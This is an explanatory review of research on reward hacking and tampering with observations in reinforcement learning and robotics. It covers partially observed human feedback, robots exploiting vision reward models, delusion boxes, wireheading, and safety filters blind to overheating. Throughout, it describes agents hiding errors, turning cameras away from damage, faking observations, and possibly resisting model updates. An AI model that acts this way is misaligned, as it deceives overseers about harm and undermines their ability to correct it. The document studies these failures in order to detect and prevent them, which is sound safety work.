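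Ordinary RLHF treats the judge's ratings as if the judge had seen everything. Lang and colleagues ask what a learning program could infer if it were given the exact beliefs the judge forms from each observation.

Imagine changing the true rewards in such a way that the judge's expected return stays the same for every possible log. The judge would then make the same choices as before, so no amount of feedback could reveal the change. The true return is recoverable, up to a constant that does not affect behaviour, exactly when no such change exists apart from zero:

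$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ maps the returns of all runs to the return the judge expects for each series of observations. Its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains the changes in returns that leave all these expectations unchanged. The other set, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains the returns that can be obtained by summing rewards for individual states.

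The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the judge considers them equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with errors hidden and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with errors shown would give a reward function that fits the feedback as well as the true one, but an agent trained on it would hide errors.

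In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install a package called NumPy, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. Stopping after Python therefore produces the same log as successfully installing NumPy, but the true return can still be recovered. Every other run produces a unique log, so the judge's choices determine the returns of those runs. Because returns are sums over single states, those returns also determine the return for stopping after Python. Subtracting that return's contribution from the rating for the ambiguous log leaves the contribution of the silent installation.

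In four test cases, a program that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy three times, and ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory leaves the reward ambiguous in that case. If the true return is recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But nobody has a table of a real person's beliefs about every possible clip, and the researchers expect people to form beliefs about a few relevant features instead of whole states.

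For robots, a more important assumption in this theory is that the agent observes the full state and only the judge has a partial view. A simulated hand can meet that condition because the simulator can report where everything is, but a robot that relies on the same camera as the judge can't. Even with the correct return function for "holding" and "hovering", the robot could not tell which of the two it was doing.

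### Opening the wrong drawer in full view

Having people judge a robot's performance is slow and expensive, so robotics groups increasingly use reward models, which are networks that return a score when given camera images and an instruction. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot's policy is trained to maximize such a score.

The task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, received the instruction and eight frames from one camera, and output a probability of success. The researchers took the actual outcome from the simulator, which Robometer could not access. A run counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. A failed run counted as a wrong-object failure if the drawer above, which was already partly open, opened more than 20 mm further.

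The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 per cent. The team then fine-tuned copies of it with different rewards, for 5,040 practice runs each, and tested them on 512 fixed starting conditions.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
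| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer is open | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase in the last row is within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so the learned reward must have caused the extra wrong-object failures.

The camera had a clear view of the upper drawer sliding open, but Robometer scored the images wrongly. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same images with an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one. With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all scores dropped to almost zero. The scores therefore reflect whether the instruction is about opening a drawer, but not which drawer it names. The experiment is evidence of what optimisation does to visual scores in general, but not of how often robots exploit a blocked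 view.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result. Suppose training maximises the score but also pays a price, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each run $\tau$ with score $r(\tau)$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

As long as the optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. Among the initial policy's runs, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all runs 0.32. In most failures, the robot achieved very little and scored close to zero. Training replaced these runs with ones that scored well, including both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore become more common without Robometer scoring them above successes.

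Success can also fall with stronger optimisation. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed random noise patterns that steer the policy's movements. One policy went from 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures in 64 runs to 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures.

### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only runs of the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on a second task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the decoy competed directly with stacks of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy.

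The team therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when a nearly red decoy lay in the second position. They predicted no increase when the target lay there, or when the training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished more reliably from the target. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two. The same rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine of the paper's main comparisons, and the team had made seven of these predictions before training.

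They then ran the drawer policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials. Three policies trained against Robometer did so in 24.2 per cent of their 120 trials, and three trained on the simulator's measure did so in 10.0 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two trained groups runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The team also tested only one cabinet, which they had built to match the simulation.

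Luo and colleagues found a repair that works in simulation. After each run, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-renders the images, and has Robometer score them. In the edited images the upper drawer hasn't moved, so opening it earns no reward. With this change, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

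This repair would be harmful in a safety cost. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program would set the vase upright again before scoring, because the instruction does not name it, and the scored images would not show the harm. The repair keeps side effects from changing the score, which is appropriate for judging whether the robot did the task but not whether it did any damage.

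### How researchers test a score

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers and which range from human judges to learned reward models and safety filters. Its main finding is that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less a high score reveals about the task.

Wan and colleagues found that researchers assess verifiers in three ways. They measure how well the scores agree with human labels, how well a policy performs after training on the scores, or how well the verifier holds up when something searches for inputs it scores wrongly. Only the third directly tests whether an optimiser can exploit the score. Luo and colleagues describe two checks that people use before they trust a reward model, which resemble the first two methods. The scores should separate successes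 from failures, and success should rise during training.

Robometer passed both. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But that figure mostly reflects easy comparisons, because in 352 of the 424 failures the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance. High accuracy on recorded runs is therefore weak evidence that a score will stay reliable during training.

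Luo and colleagues propose a test to run before training. Engineers collect runs of the initial policy, label the outcomes and compare the average score for each outcome. If a type of failure scores higher than the runs it competes with, training will probably make it more common. The test took between 120 and 512 runs in their studies, at most about a tenth of a training run.

Whether the test can detect hidden harms depends on where the labels come from. In a simulator, the program can look up the true state. For physical robots, Luo and colleagues suggest that a person label the runs from video. This works for drawers, but a person watching the hovering hand through the same camera would label it a success, and the test would miss the error. Labels with such errors also cause trouble when engineers train a readout on them. The test also covers only behaviour that the initial policy already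 shows, so if that policy has never blocked the camera, there are no such runs to compare.

### Adding another camera

A second camera at the side is an obvious remedy for the hovering hand, but neither the OpenAI case nor CriticHack shows how much it would help. OpenAI improved the existing view instead, and the reward models in CriticHack score frames from one camera. Luo and colleagues did use a small success classifier to train some policies, with features from the policy's own two cameras, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But they had trained this classifier on true outcomes from the simulator for this one task, which alone may explain the result.

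In Lang and colleagues' terms, a second camera helps if it distinguishes runs that look the same from the first. How much it helps depends on how the system combines the two views. Suppose a real grasp scores 0.9 from both sides, a failed attempt scores 0.1 from both sides, and a hovering hand scores 0.9 from the front and 0.1 from the side. The agent still succeeds in only 40 per cent of its attempts, so trying to grasp scores 0.42 on average. With only the front camera, hovering scores 0.9. If the system averages the two views, hovering scores 0.5, which is still better than trying to grasp until the agent succeeds in more than half its attempts. If the system takes the lower score, hovering scores 0.1 and the agent has a reason to practise grasping.

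If the arm blocks the side view during a real grasp, taking the lower score may give that grasp 0.1 as well. The agent will then learn to hold things so that both cameras have a clear view, even when this is slower or less secure, which is overjustification. Both cameras may also miss some places, such as the inside of a closed hand. A second camera would probably not have helped much with the drawer task, because it would have shown the same wrong drawer to the same reward model.

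Engineers can also keep the side camera out of the reward. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that are independent of the reward. If the side camera's images never affect the score, training won't tend to make them look good, and a person who compares the two views of a few dozen runs would probably notice a hand that is holding nothing. The engineers lose some of this independence each time they adjust the reward because of what the side camera shows.

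## Fake diamonds on the lens and rewards computed from beliefs

A side camera that never affects the reward stays informative because the robot gains nothing from what the images show. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to any agent that learns from rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw a diagram of which variables influence which others and check whether a path leads from the agent's actions through its sensor to its reward.

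Their example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the agent's designers want diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds its latest view of the goal area contains. Two squares corrupt this view. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to a visible square, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to part of its lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

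The board has one real diamond. If each diamond counts for 1, an agent that pushes the real diamond to the goal area earns at most 1 per step. An agent that first collects four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area can earn up to 4 per step without pushing the real one.

### The route from an action to the reward

The route that matters has four stops:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

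$A_1$ is the agent's action, $O_2$ its next observation and $R_2$ the reward computed from that observation. $\Theta^O_2$ is the observation function, which determines what the camera would show for each arrangement of the board. Stepping on the fake-diamond square changes this function, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. An honest agent instead moves the real diamond, and the camera shows the result.

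Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. No such goal can exist unless the diagram has a path from the action through the event to the reward. But a path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. If collecting a fake diamond took 1,000 steps and the run ended after 50, the diagram would look the same, but tampering would not increase the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that an ordinary agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. Showing that it does requires a calculation with specific numbers, as with the eleven-move plan in Armstrong's grid world.

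The diagram also contains a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. The agent uses its camera to decide what to do, so a corrupted view makes it perform worse, which gives it some reason to keep the camera accurate. The strength of that reason depends on what else can go wrong. In the vase example, the shortcut with the camera turned away has a cost of 1.2 and the slow route has a cost of 2. If a bumper switch adds a cost of 5 whenever the robot hits a doorpost, the shortcut still has the lower expected cost as long as turning the camera away causes a collision in fewer than 16 per cent of runs.

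Even this partial protection disappears if the agent and the reward use different observations. In Camera Dropbox, the agent knew where every box was, so it lost no information by blocking the camera. Engineers create the same situation when they give a robot its own cameras but compute the safety cost from a separate camera on the wall.

### When a changed view counts as tampering

If an agent holds a picture of a tidy room in front of a camera's lens, the camera still works perfectly and shows whatever is in front of it. The relation between the full state of the world and the image has not changed either, because the full state includes the picture. Everitt and colleagues therefore relate the image only to the features that matter for the task, and say that an agent tampers if it changes this relation beyond the range the designers intended. They loosely test what the relation is by changing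 the relevant feature and seeing what happens to the image. With the picture in place, the image would stay the same even if somebody smashed the vase.

By this test, a robot changes the relation when its arm covers the vase or when it turns its camera to the wall. But both also happen in ordinary work, and Everitt and colleagues mention turning the head as a variation that designers often permit. Whether either counts as tampering therefore depends on the intended range. The designers of the living-room robot might require a view of the vase whenever the robot is within a metre of it. Turning the camera away in the hall would then be fine, but turning it away on the short cut would be tampering, even if the robot did it to look for the door, because the definition does not depend on motive.

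Acting out of frame does not count as tampering if the vase was always outside the frame, because the image never depended on it. Carrying the vase out of the frame first does count, unless the designers meant the robot to be free to take vases to other rooms. The move leaves the camera unchanged, but smashing the vase would have changed the image before the move and no longer does so afterwards.

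A rule against tampering would not protect the vase that was never in view. A planner can also exploit this gap by choosing a route past an unseen vase over one past a visible vase. Nor would the rule have prevented the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues measured, because the images in those cases were accurate and the reward model scored them wrongly.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an agent with complete control over its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. Each action consists of a move in the world and a program $d$ for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the program passes each observation on unchanged.

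They asked which kinds of ideal agent would use the box. An agent whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1 can simply set that reward to 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could get the full reward honestly in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

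$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists, rising to about 91 per cent if honest work earns 0.9. The agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring.

An agent whose goal depends on its observations uses the box when faking the right observations is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that tries to predict its next observation uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than proofs.

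They then let the environment alter the agent's program, which gives the agent a reason to watch for danger. An agent that receives its reward as a separate number can replace that number and leave the rest of the observation intact. If the agent's goal depends on the whole observation, tampering with it blinds the agent, so it might first look for a safe place or get rid of threats. Similarly, a robot whose safety cost comes from its only camera can't keep the vase out of the cost calculation without losing sight of the vase.

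### Hibbard's proposal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about seeing them, and watching a film does not change what he believes about them.

His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its past actions and observations, $h$. The model gives a probability for each possible history $z$ of the hidden variables, and the utility is the average over these histories:

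$$u(h) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

This is the same calculation as the expected cost of the vase under a belief state, except that here the agent must also learn the model.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, utility depends on a true-or-false variable that the agent observes directly and that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. It can also overwrite what it observes, which amounts to a simple delusion box. If it keeps observing the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observations, the average drops to 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

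In this example the agent receives utility directly for knowing something. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe. Similarly, in the vase example, a robot with correct beliefs no longer gains anything by looking away, but it loses only the time needed to turn the camera. It has a further reason to look at the vase only if it can use what it sees, for example by stopping when the vase wobbles.

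Wireheading is an older name for an agent manipulating its own reward signal. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument works for errors that hurt the agent, but it is much weaker for a model that fails to retain hidden damage, because that error lowers the computed cost of harmful plans and so makes the planner more likely to choose them.

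### An agent that misleads itself about its goal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) identifies another gap in Hibbard's argument, which is that some utility functions directly reward self-delusion. A safety cost computed from camera images could do this by accident. If none of the recorded failures shows a bare wall, a readout trained on them may rate bare walls as safe.

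They also considered agents that learn from rewards what they should value. For example, a chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If the program loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to always report 1, the report fits only the less likely hypothesis, so the program concludes that losing was good. It can predict this conclusion when it makes the plan, so the plan has an expected value of 1.

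Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if the rewards it predicts from its sensor afterward have the same probabilities as the rewards it would expect from its current beliefs about the goal. This rule forbids fixing the sensor at 1. Losing is then worth −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. They compare the rule to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that the fridge has milk, though seeing milk should.

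In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state with a falsified reward, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states whose reward was not falsified. But the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's predictions about rewards to agree with its beliefs about the goal whenever the sensor is working. How to ensure this in general is an open question.

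### Rewards computed from the whole history

Everitt and colleagues examine two ways to stop an agent from gaining reward through a corrupted view. One is a *history-based reward*, which depends on all past actions and observations instead of just the latest image. They show that such a reward can always prevent the problem if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task. The reward function can check the record and give reward only if the agent has followed that rule. On the diamond board, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks to the right and stops. An agent that leaves this route to collect fake diamonds would get no reward, whatever its view shows.

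They admit that this is hardly practical, because anyone who can write down the right actions can program the agent to take them. A useful reward function would detect from the record whether the task succeeded and leave the agent to work out which actions to take.

The record contains quite good evidence about the vase even if the last image shows a wall. Earlier images show the vase beside the short cut, and the motor commands show that the robot took the short cut and turned its camera. If the reward function assigns such a record a cost of 5, half that of a broken vase, the plan's total cost is 6.2 again and the robot takes the slow route. But to assign the right cost to records that its designers did not foresee, the reward function has to infer what probably happened to the vase, which is the job of a belief state.

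### Rewards computed from beliefs

A *belief-based reward* is computed from the agent's belief state, as Hibbard proposed. Everitt and colleagues say the belief state can be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network with memory. Images affect the reward only through what the agent infers from them. If the agent's model keeps track of which diamonds are fake, collecting four fake ones doesn't increase the reward.

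The agent could still gain by interfering with its model. A retrained model may encode the same belief differently, for example by representing 90 per cent confidence that the vase is whole as (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1). A reward function designed for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers how a retrained model would change its later actions may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model, which could mean resisting an update.

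Everitt and colleagues remove this goal by having the agent plan as if its current model would choose all its future actions. Its present action then can't affect the reward it is maximising by changing a future model. The result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also covers only the agent's incentives, so engineers who retrain the predictor still have to make sure the old readout fits the new latents.

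The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Finding hidden facts in a learned latent is itself a research problem. Hibbard describes the same difficulty from the designer's side. Before the agent has learned anything about the world, a designer may specify that utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. Something in the learned model must later match "John Smith" and his health, and if nothing does, the agent may fail.

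Even correct beliefs can leave an incentive to look away, depending on how the readout turns them into a cost. If an agent updates its beliefs correctly, its belief that the vase is broken stays the same on average over the images it might receive:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, b(\text{broken} \mid o) = b(\text{broken})$$

Pointing the camera elsewhere therefore can't by itself lower the average of a cost proportional to this belief, but it can lower a cost that depends on a threshold. Suppose the readout adds 10 when the belief in a breakage exceeds 0.6, and nothing otherwise. On the short cut with the vase in view, the camera shows a broken vase half the time, so the plan's cost averages 1 plus 5. With the camera turned away, the belief stays at 0.5, the readout adds nothing and the plan costs 1.2. The planner picks this plan over the slow route even though its beliefs are right throughout. A threshold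 of 0.4 would raise the plan's cost to 11.2. Many safety filters compare a probability with a threshold, so their designers should set the threshold below any risk they would not accept without seeing the outcome.

A belief state also cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. If no action or observation gave any information about the vase, the robot can only rely on how often vases break in general. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can encourage the agent to produce clearer evidence by giving reward only when the record shows that the task is complete. A safety cost could work the same way, adding a penalty of 10 at the end of a run unless a recent image shows the vase whole. Then a robot that turned its camera away would have to look back, and half the time it would find the vase broken and receive the penalty anyway. But somebody has to list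 what the robot must inspect. A robot that inspects every fragile object after each errand may also spend more time producing evidence than working, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

### A breakage that no camera sees again

Developers usually train a predictive model to predict future observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this training encourages the model to represent a fact only if some possible future observation could reveal it. The diamond board meets this condition because a fifth fake clears the view and makes the real diamond visible again. A model that stored the real diamond's location predicts this observation more accurately.

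Now imagine a robot that clears a shelf and pushes a glass over the back edge. The glass drops into the gap behind the shelf, where it either shatters or lands on a rolled-up carpet. The training recordings contain many such falls, but nobody ever moves the shelf. The model will probably learn that the glass is no longer on the shelf, because later images show the empty space. Whether the glass shattered makes no difference to any later image. For every plan $a$ and every series of future observations $o$,

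$$\Pr(o \mid \text{shattered}, a) = \Pr(o \mid \text{intact}, a)$$

A model that uses the same latent for both outcomes then has the same error on these predictions as a model that distinguishes the outcomes. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a larger network would change this.

If the camera occasionally looks behind the shelf, training favors a model that remembers whether the glass broke, but only weakly. Suppose one glass in ten shatters, the images of the fall show which ones do, and one run in a hundred ends with a look behind the shelf. A model that doesn't remember the outcome can only predict a one-in-ten chance of broken glass. It loses an average of about 0.47 bits of accuracy in each run with a look. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Averaged over all runs, the loss is less than 0.005 bits. Predicting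 the rest of the image involves far larger errors, so a network with limited capacity may well fail to remember whether the glass broke.

The model may represent the breakage anyway. If it has learned from visible falls that glasses shatter on hard floors, it may apply that pattern to a glass that falls behind the shelf. Experiments are needed to determine whether existing predictors keep track of hidden objects at all. Engineers can also train the model to predict another signal, such as sound from a microphone, so that the breakage does affect a future observation.

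### Faulty sensors in simulated robots

Everitt and colleagues called for practical versions of these designs and for experiments to test them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a related method, in which an agent uses its current standards to decide whether to learn from a surprising reward.

The agent first uses data that contain no tampering to learn a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action in a given state, and a value function, which estimates the total of later rewards. If a new reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both copies for a fixed number of steps. Each copy's score is the sum of the rewards that the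 current reward model predicts for those steps and the value function's estimate of what would follow, with later rewards given slightly less weight.

If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the agent rejects every experience that would lower its true performance by more than $2\epsilon$.

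The team tested the method on three simulated robots with flawed rewards. Ant, a four-legged robot, earns reward for running forward. When its speed exceeds 3.5 and its total contact force exceeds 400, the program adds a bonus of ten times the force. This imitates motion sensors that give inflated speed readings when the feet hit the ground hard. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, gets a bonus when it runs faster than 6 with its front tip close to the ground, as if an optical speed sensor failed at short range. Reacher, a robot arm, gets 50 points for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps in a row, as if holding down a hidden button. They left these bonuses out when they measured true performance.

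Over ten runs per task, ordinary training exploited the flawed rewards. With the check, true performance came close to that of an agent trained on the true reward, though the average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower. Recordings of random movements were enough as starting data, because these movements rarely trigger the bonuses. Training with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to the check. The team also trained a reward model on the starting data, froze it, and trained an agent on its predictions without the check. On average, this agent matched the one trained on the true reward in all three robot tasks. It was somewhat less reliable. In HalfCheetah, three of its ten runs ended below the true-reward agent's worst run, compared with one run for the method with the check. In Ant, the figures were three and two. With ten runs each, these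 differences could easily be due to chance. The check made a clear difference in a grid world where the starting data had not taught the reward model the true reward.

The simulated faults also affect only the reward. Opryshko and colleagues describe the robot's other measurements as accurate, and the program scored the copies by running them in the simulator itself. Another grid world in the paper is more like the vase example. An agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the team gave the program a model of the world that the bucket did not affect.

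Hidden damage might not trigger the check. A false bonus is surprising, but a robot that turns its camera to the wall receives an image of a wall and no penalty, as a reward model trained on images would predict. The robot would then learn from the experience unchecked. Checking every experience would not help as long as the scores come from the same images, because the copy that has learned to look away would score better.

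## A hot pan and an opaque bottle: harms a colour camera cannot show

Some harms do not show in a colour camera's images even when the robot keeps the camera pointed at them. Wax can overheat in full view while the image hardly changes, and an opaque bottle looks the same from outside whether or not it contains rice. Kim and colleagues built a robot experiment around each of these examples. They first posted the wax experiment in October 2025 and added the rice experiment in a later version of the paper.

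The wax is an example of what they call an *estimation gap*, in which the current observations do not reveal a quantity that decides whether harm is occurring now. The rice is an example of a *prediction gap*. Spilled rice on a table is easy to see, but the images from before the spill give the robot too little to forecast it. In both cases the information is missing from the images themselves. (An encoder can also drop an obstacle that the image does show, a case that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines.)

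### Holding a pan over a hot plate

In the wax experiment, a Franka Research 3 arm grips a pan of wax, and its ordinary controller holds the pan over a hot plate. The safety filter is supposed to lift the pan before the wax gets too hot. During data collection, an infrared camera films the scene alongside the colour camera, and the researchers label a moment unsafe when the infrared image is brighter than a set level.

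They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together. Both models carry a latent from frame to frame, update it with the robot's last action and the new image, and learn by reconstructing the images from it. Training the safety classifier also adjusted the rest of the model, including the encoder. Unlike the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2-AC, this encoder was therefore trained to keep whatever the images showed about overheating.

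The filter is least-restrictive, meaning it takes over only when the learned safety value of the robot's next action falls to a threshold. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) had proposed it for failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter's monitor, which estimates the safety value, and its fallback policy both learn by trial and error inside the world model, in rollouts of up to 16 steps, or about five seconds of heating. A world model that is wrong about heat can therefore cause errors in the monitor, the fallback policy or both.

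With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, usually just before the wax reached the unsafe level. The 95 per cent interval for that rate extends down to 80 per cent. The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 trials and left it on the hot plate in the other 17.

On average, the colour-only monitor took over at a lower temperature than the monitor with infrared, though the temperature varied a great deal from trial to trial. But the fallback policy that then took control mostly left the pan where it was. Checking only how early the filter intervened would have missed this and made the filter look cautious. In one recorded sequence that Kim and colleagues show, the colour-only model predicts that lifting the pan will lead to a failure, while the model with infrared correctly predicts a safe outcome. They conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning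 how.

### A vehicle that stays where it burns

Kim and colleagues also built a simulated version of the problem, in which they could control exactly what each camera shows. A small vehicle drives on a plane with a hot disc in the middle. It heats up inside the disc, cools down outside it, and counts as unsafe when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The infrared image shows the heat as brightness. In the colour image, the vehicle looks unharmed while it is inside the disc. If it has overheated, it looks burnt once it leaves, and stays that way even after it has cooled.

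Each test began with the vehicle cool and stationary inside the disc. The filter trained with infrared accelerated the vehicle out of the disc before it overheated. The colour-only filter stopped the vehicle and kept it inside, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. The project page for the paper's first version, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), warns that such controllers "can appear safe while actually failing to prevent danger".

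Staying put is like the robot's plan to turn its camera away from the vase. Suppose a policy has no information about the vehicle's temperature and assigns a one-in-five chance that a vehicle inside the disc has already overheated. Driving out then has the same chance of producing a picture of a burnt vehicle, while staying has none. If only visible burns count, the policy stays. A policy with the information that this vehicle is still cool can drive out without that risk.

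The classification results do not quite fit this explanation. The researchers based the labels on the true heat, so they had not taught the classifier that hidden overheating was safe. On test data, the colour-only model classified a safe vehicle as unsafe in 10.4 per cent of cases and an unsafe vehicle as safe in only 1.3 per cent. If many of those false alarms came from inside the disc, the model should have rated staying there as risky too. The policy may still have stayed because a visibly burnt vehicle got an even worse score. Kim and colleagues show the behaviour in example runs and give no rate for it, so their results clearly show that training can produce such a policy, but not how reliably it does.

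### Measuring what an image reveals about harm

It would be useful to know before building a filter whether the camera can support it. Kim and colleagues measure how far an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. The uncertainty beforehand is the entropy $H(Y)$, measured in bits, and the average uncertainty that remains after the observation is $H(Y \mid X)$. The difference between the two is the mutual information $I(Y;X)$. Dividing it by $H(Y)$ gives a number between 0 and 1:

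$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The measure is 0 if the images don't help predict the label and 1 if they fully determine it. In the wax experiment, it was much higher for infrared images than for colour images.

Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid X)$ exactly for camera images, so the researchers train a classifier that gives a probability for each label. They approximate $H(Y \mid X)$ by the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. This average cannot fall below the true remaining uncertainty, except through sampling error, so the resulting information estimate is a lower bound on the information in the images. A low estimate may only mean that the classifier is poor. The estimate is also slightly noisy. In the simulation, it was 0.909 for infrared images alone and 0.903 for infrared and colour together, although adding a camera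 cannot remove information.

The two cameras look much more alike when compared by accuracy than by normalised mutual information. In the simulation, a classifier was right 86.4 per cent of the time on colour images and 98.2 per cent on infrared images, so the colour camera seems decent and the infrared camera better. The normalised mutual information was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared.

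The difference arises because most moments are safe. Suppose 80 per cent of moments in a task are safe, and a camera reveals only a quarter of the unsafe ones, while the rest look exactly like safe moments. A classifier that answers "unsafe" for the visible failures and "safe" for everything else is right 85 per cent of the time, although it misses three failures out of four. Always answering "safe" would be right 80 per cent of the time. The camera reduces uncertainty about the label only from 0.72 to 0.60 bits, so the normalised mutual information is about 0.17. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe moments, exposes more of the problem. In the simulation it was 73.8 per cent for colour and 96.6 per cent for infrared.

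Kim and colleagues repeat the check at two later stages, testing whether the latent gives the right label for the current moment and whether the model still gives the right labels after predicting 16 steps without new images. The prediction test is the one that matters for a prediction gap, because images of spilled rice fully show the spill.

Measuring the images first also keeps engineers from blaming the encoder for losing information that the images never contained. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports such a case with simulated materials of different stiffness. Neither readouts from the latent nor readouts from the original images did better than chance, so there was no sign that the encoder had discarded anything. A better encoder would not have helped, though a more suitable test movement might have revealed the stiffness.

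A more basic limitation is that the measure needs labels. In the wax experiment these came from the infrared camera, so somebody had already thought of temperature as a hazard. The measure can confirm a suspected blind spot and compare sensors that might fix it, but it can't find one that nobody suspects.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

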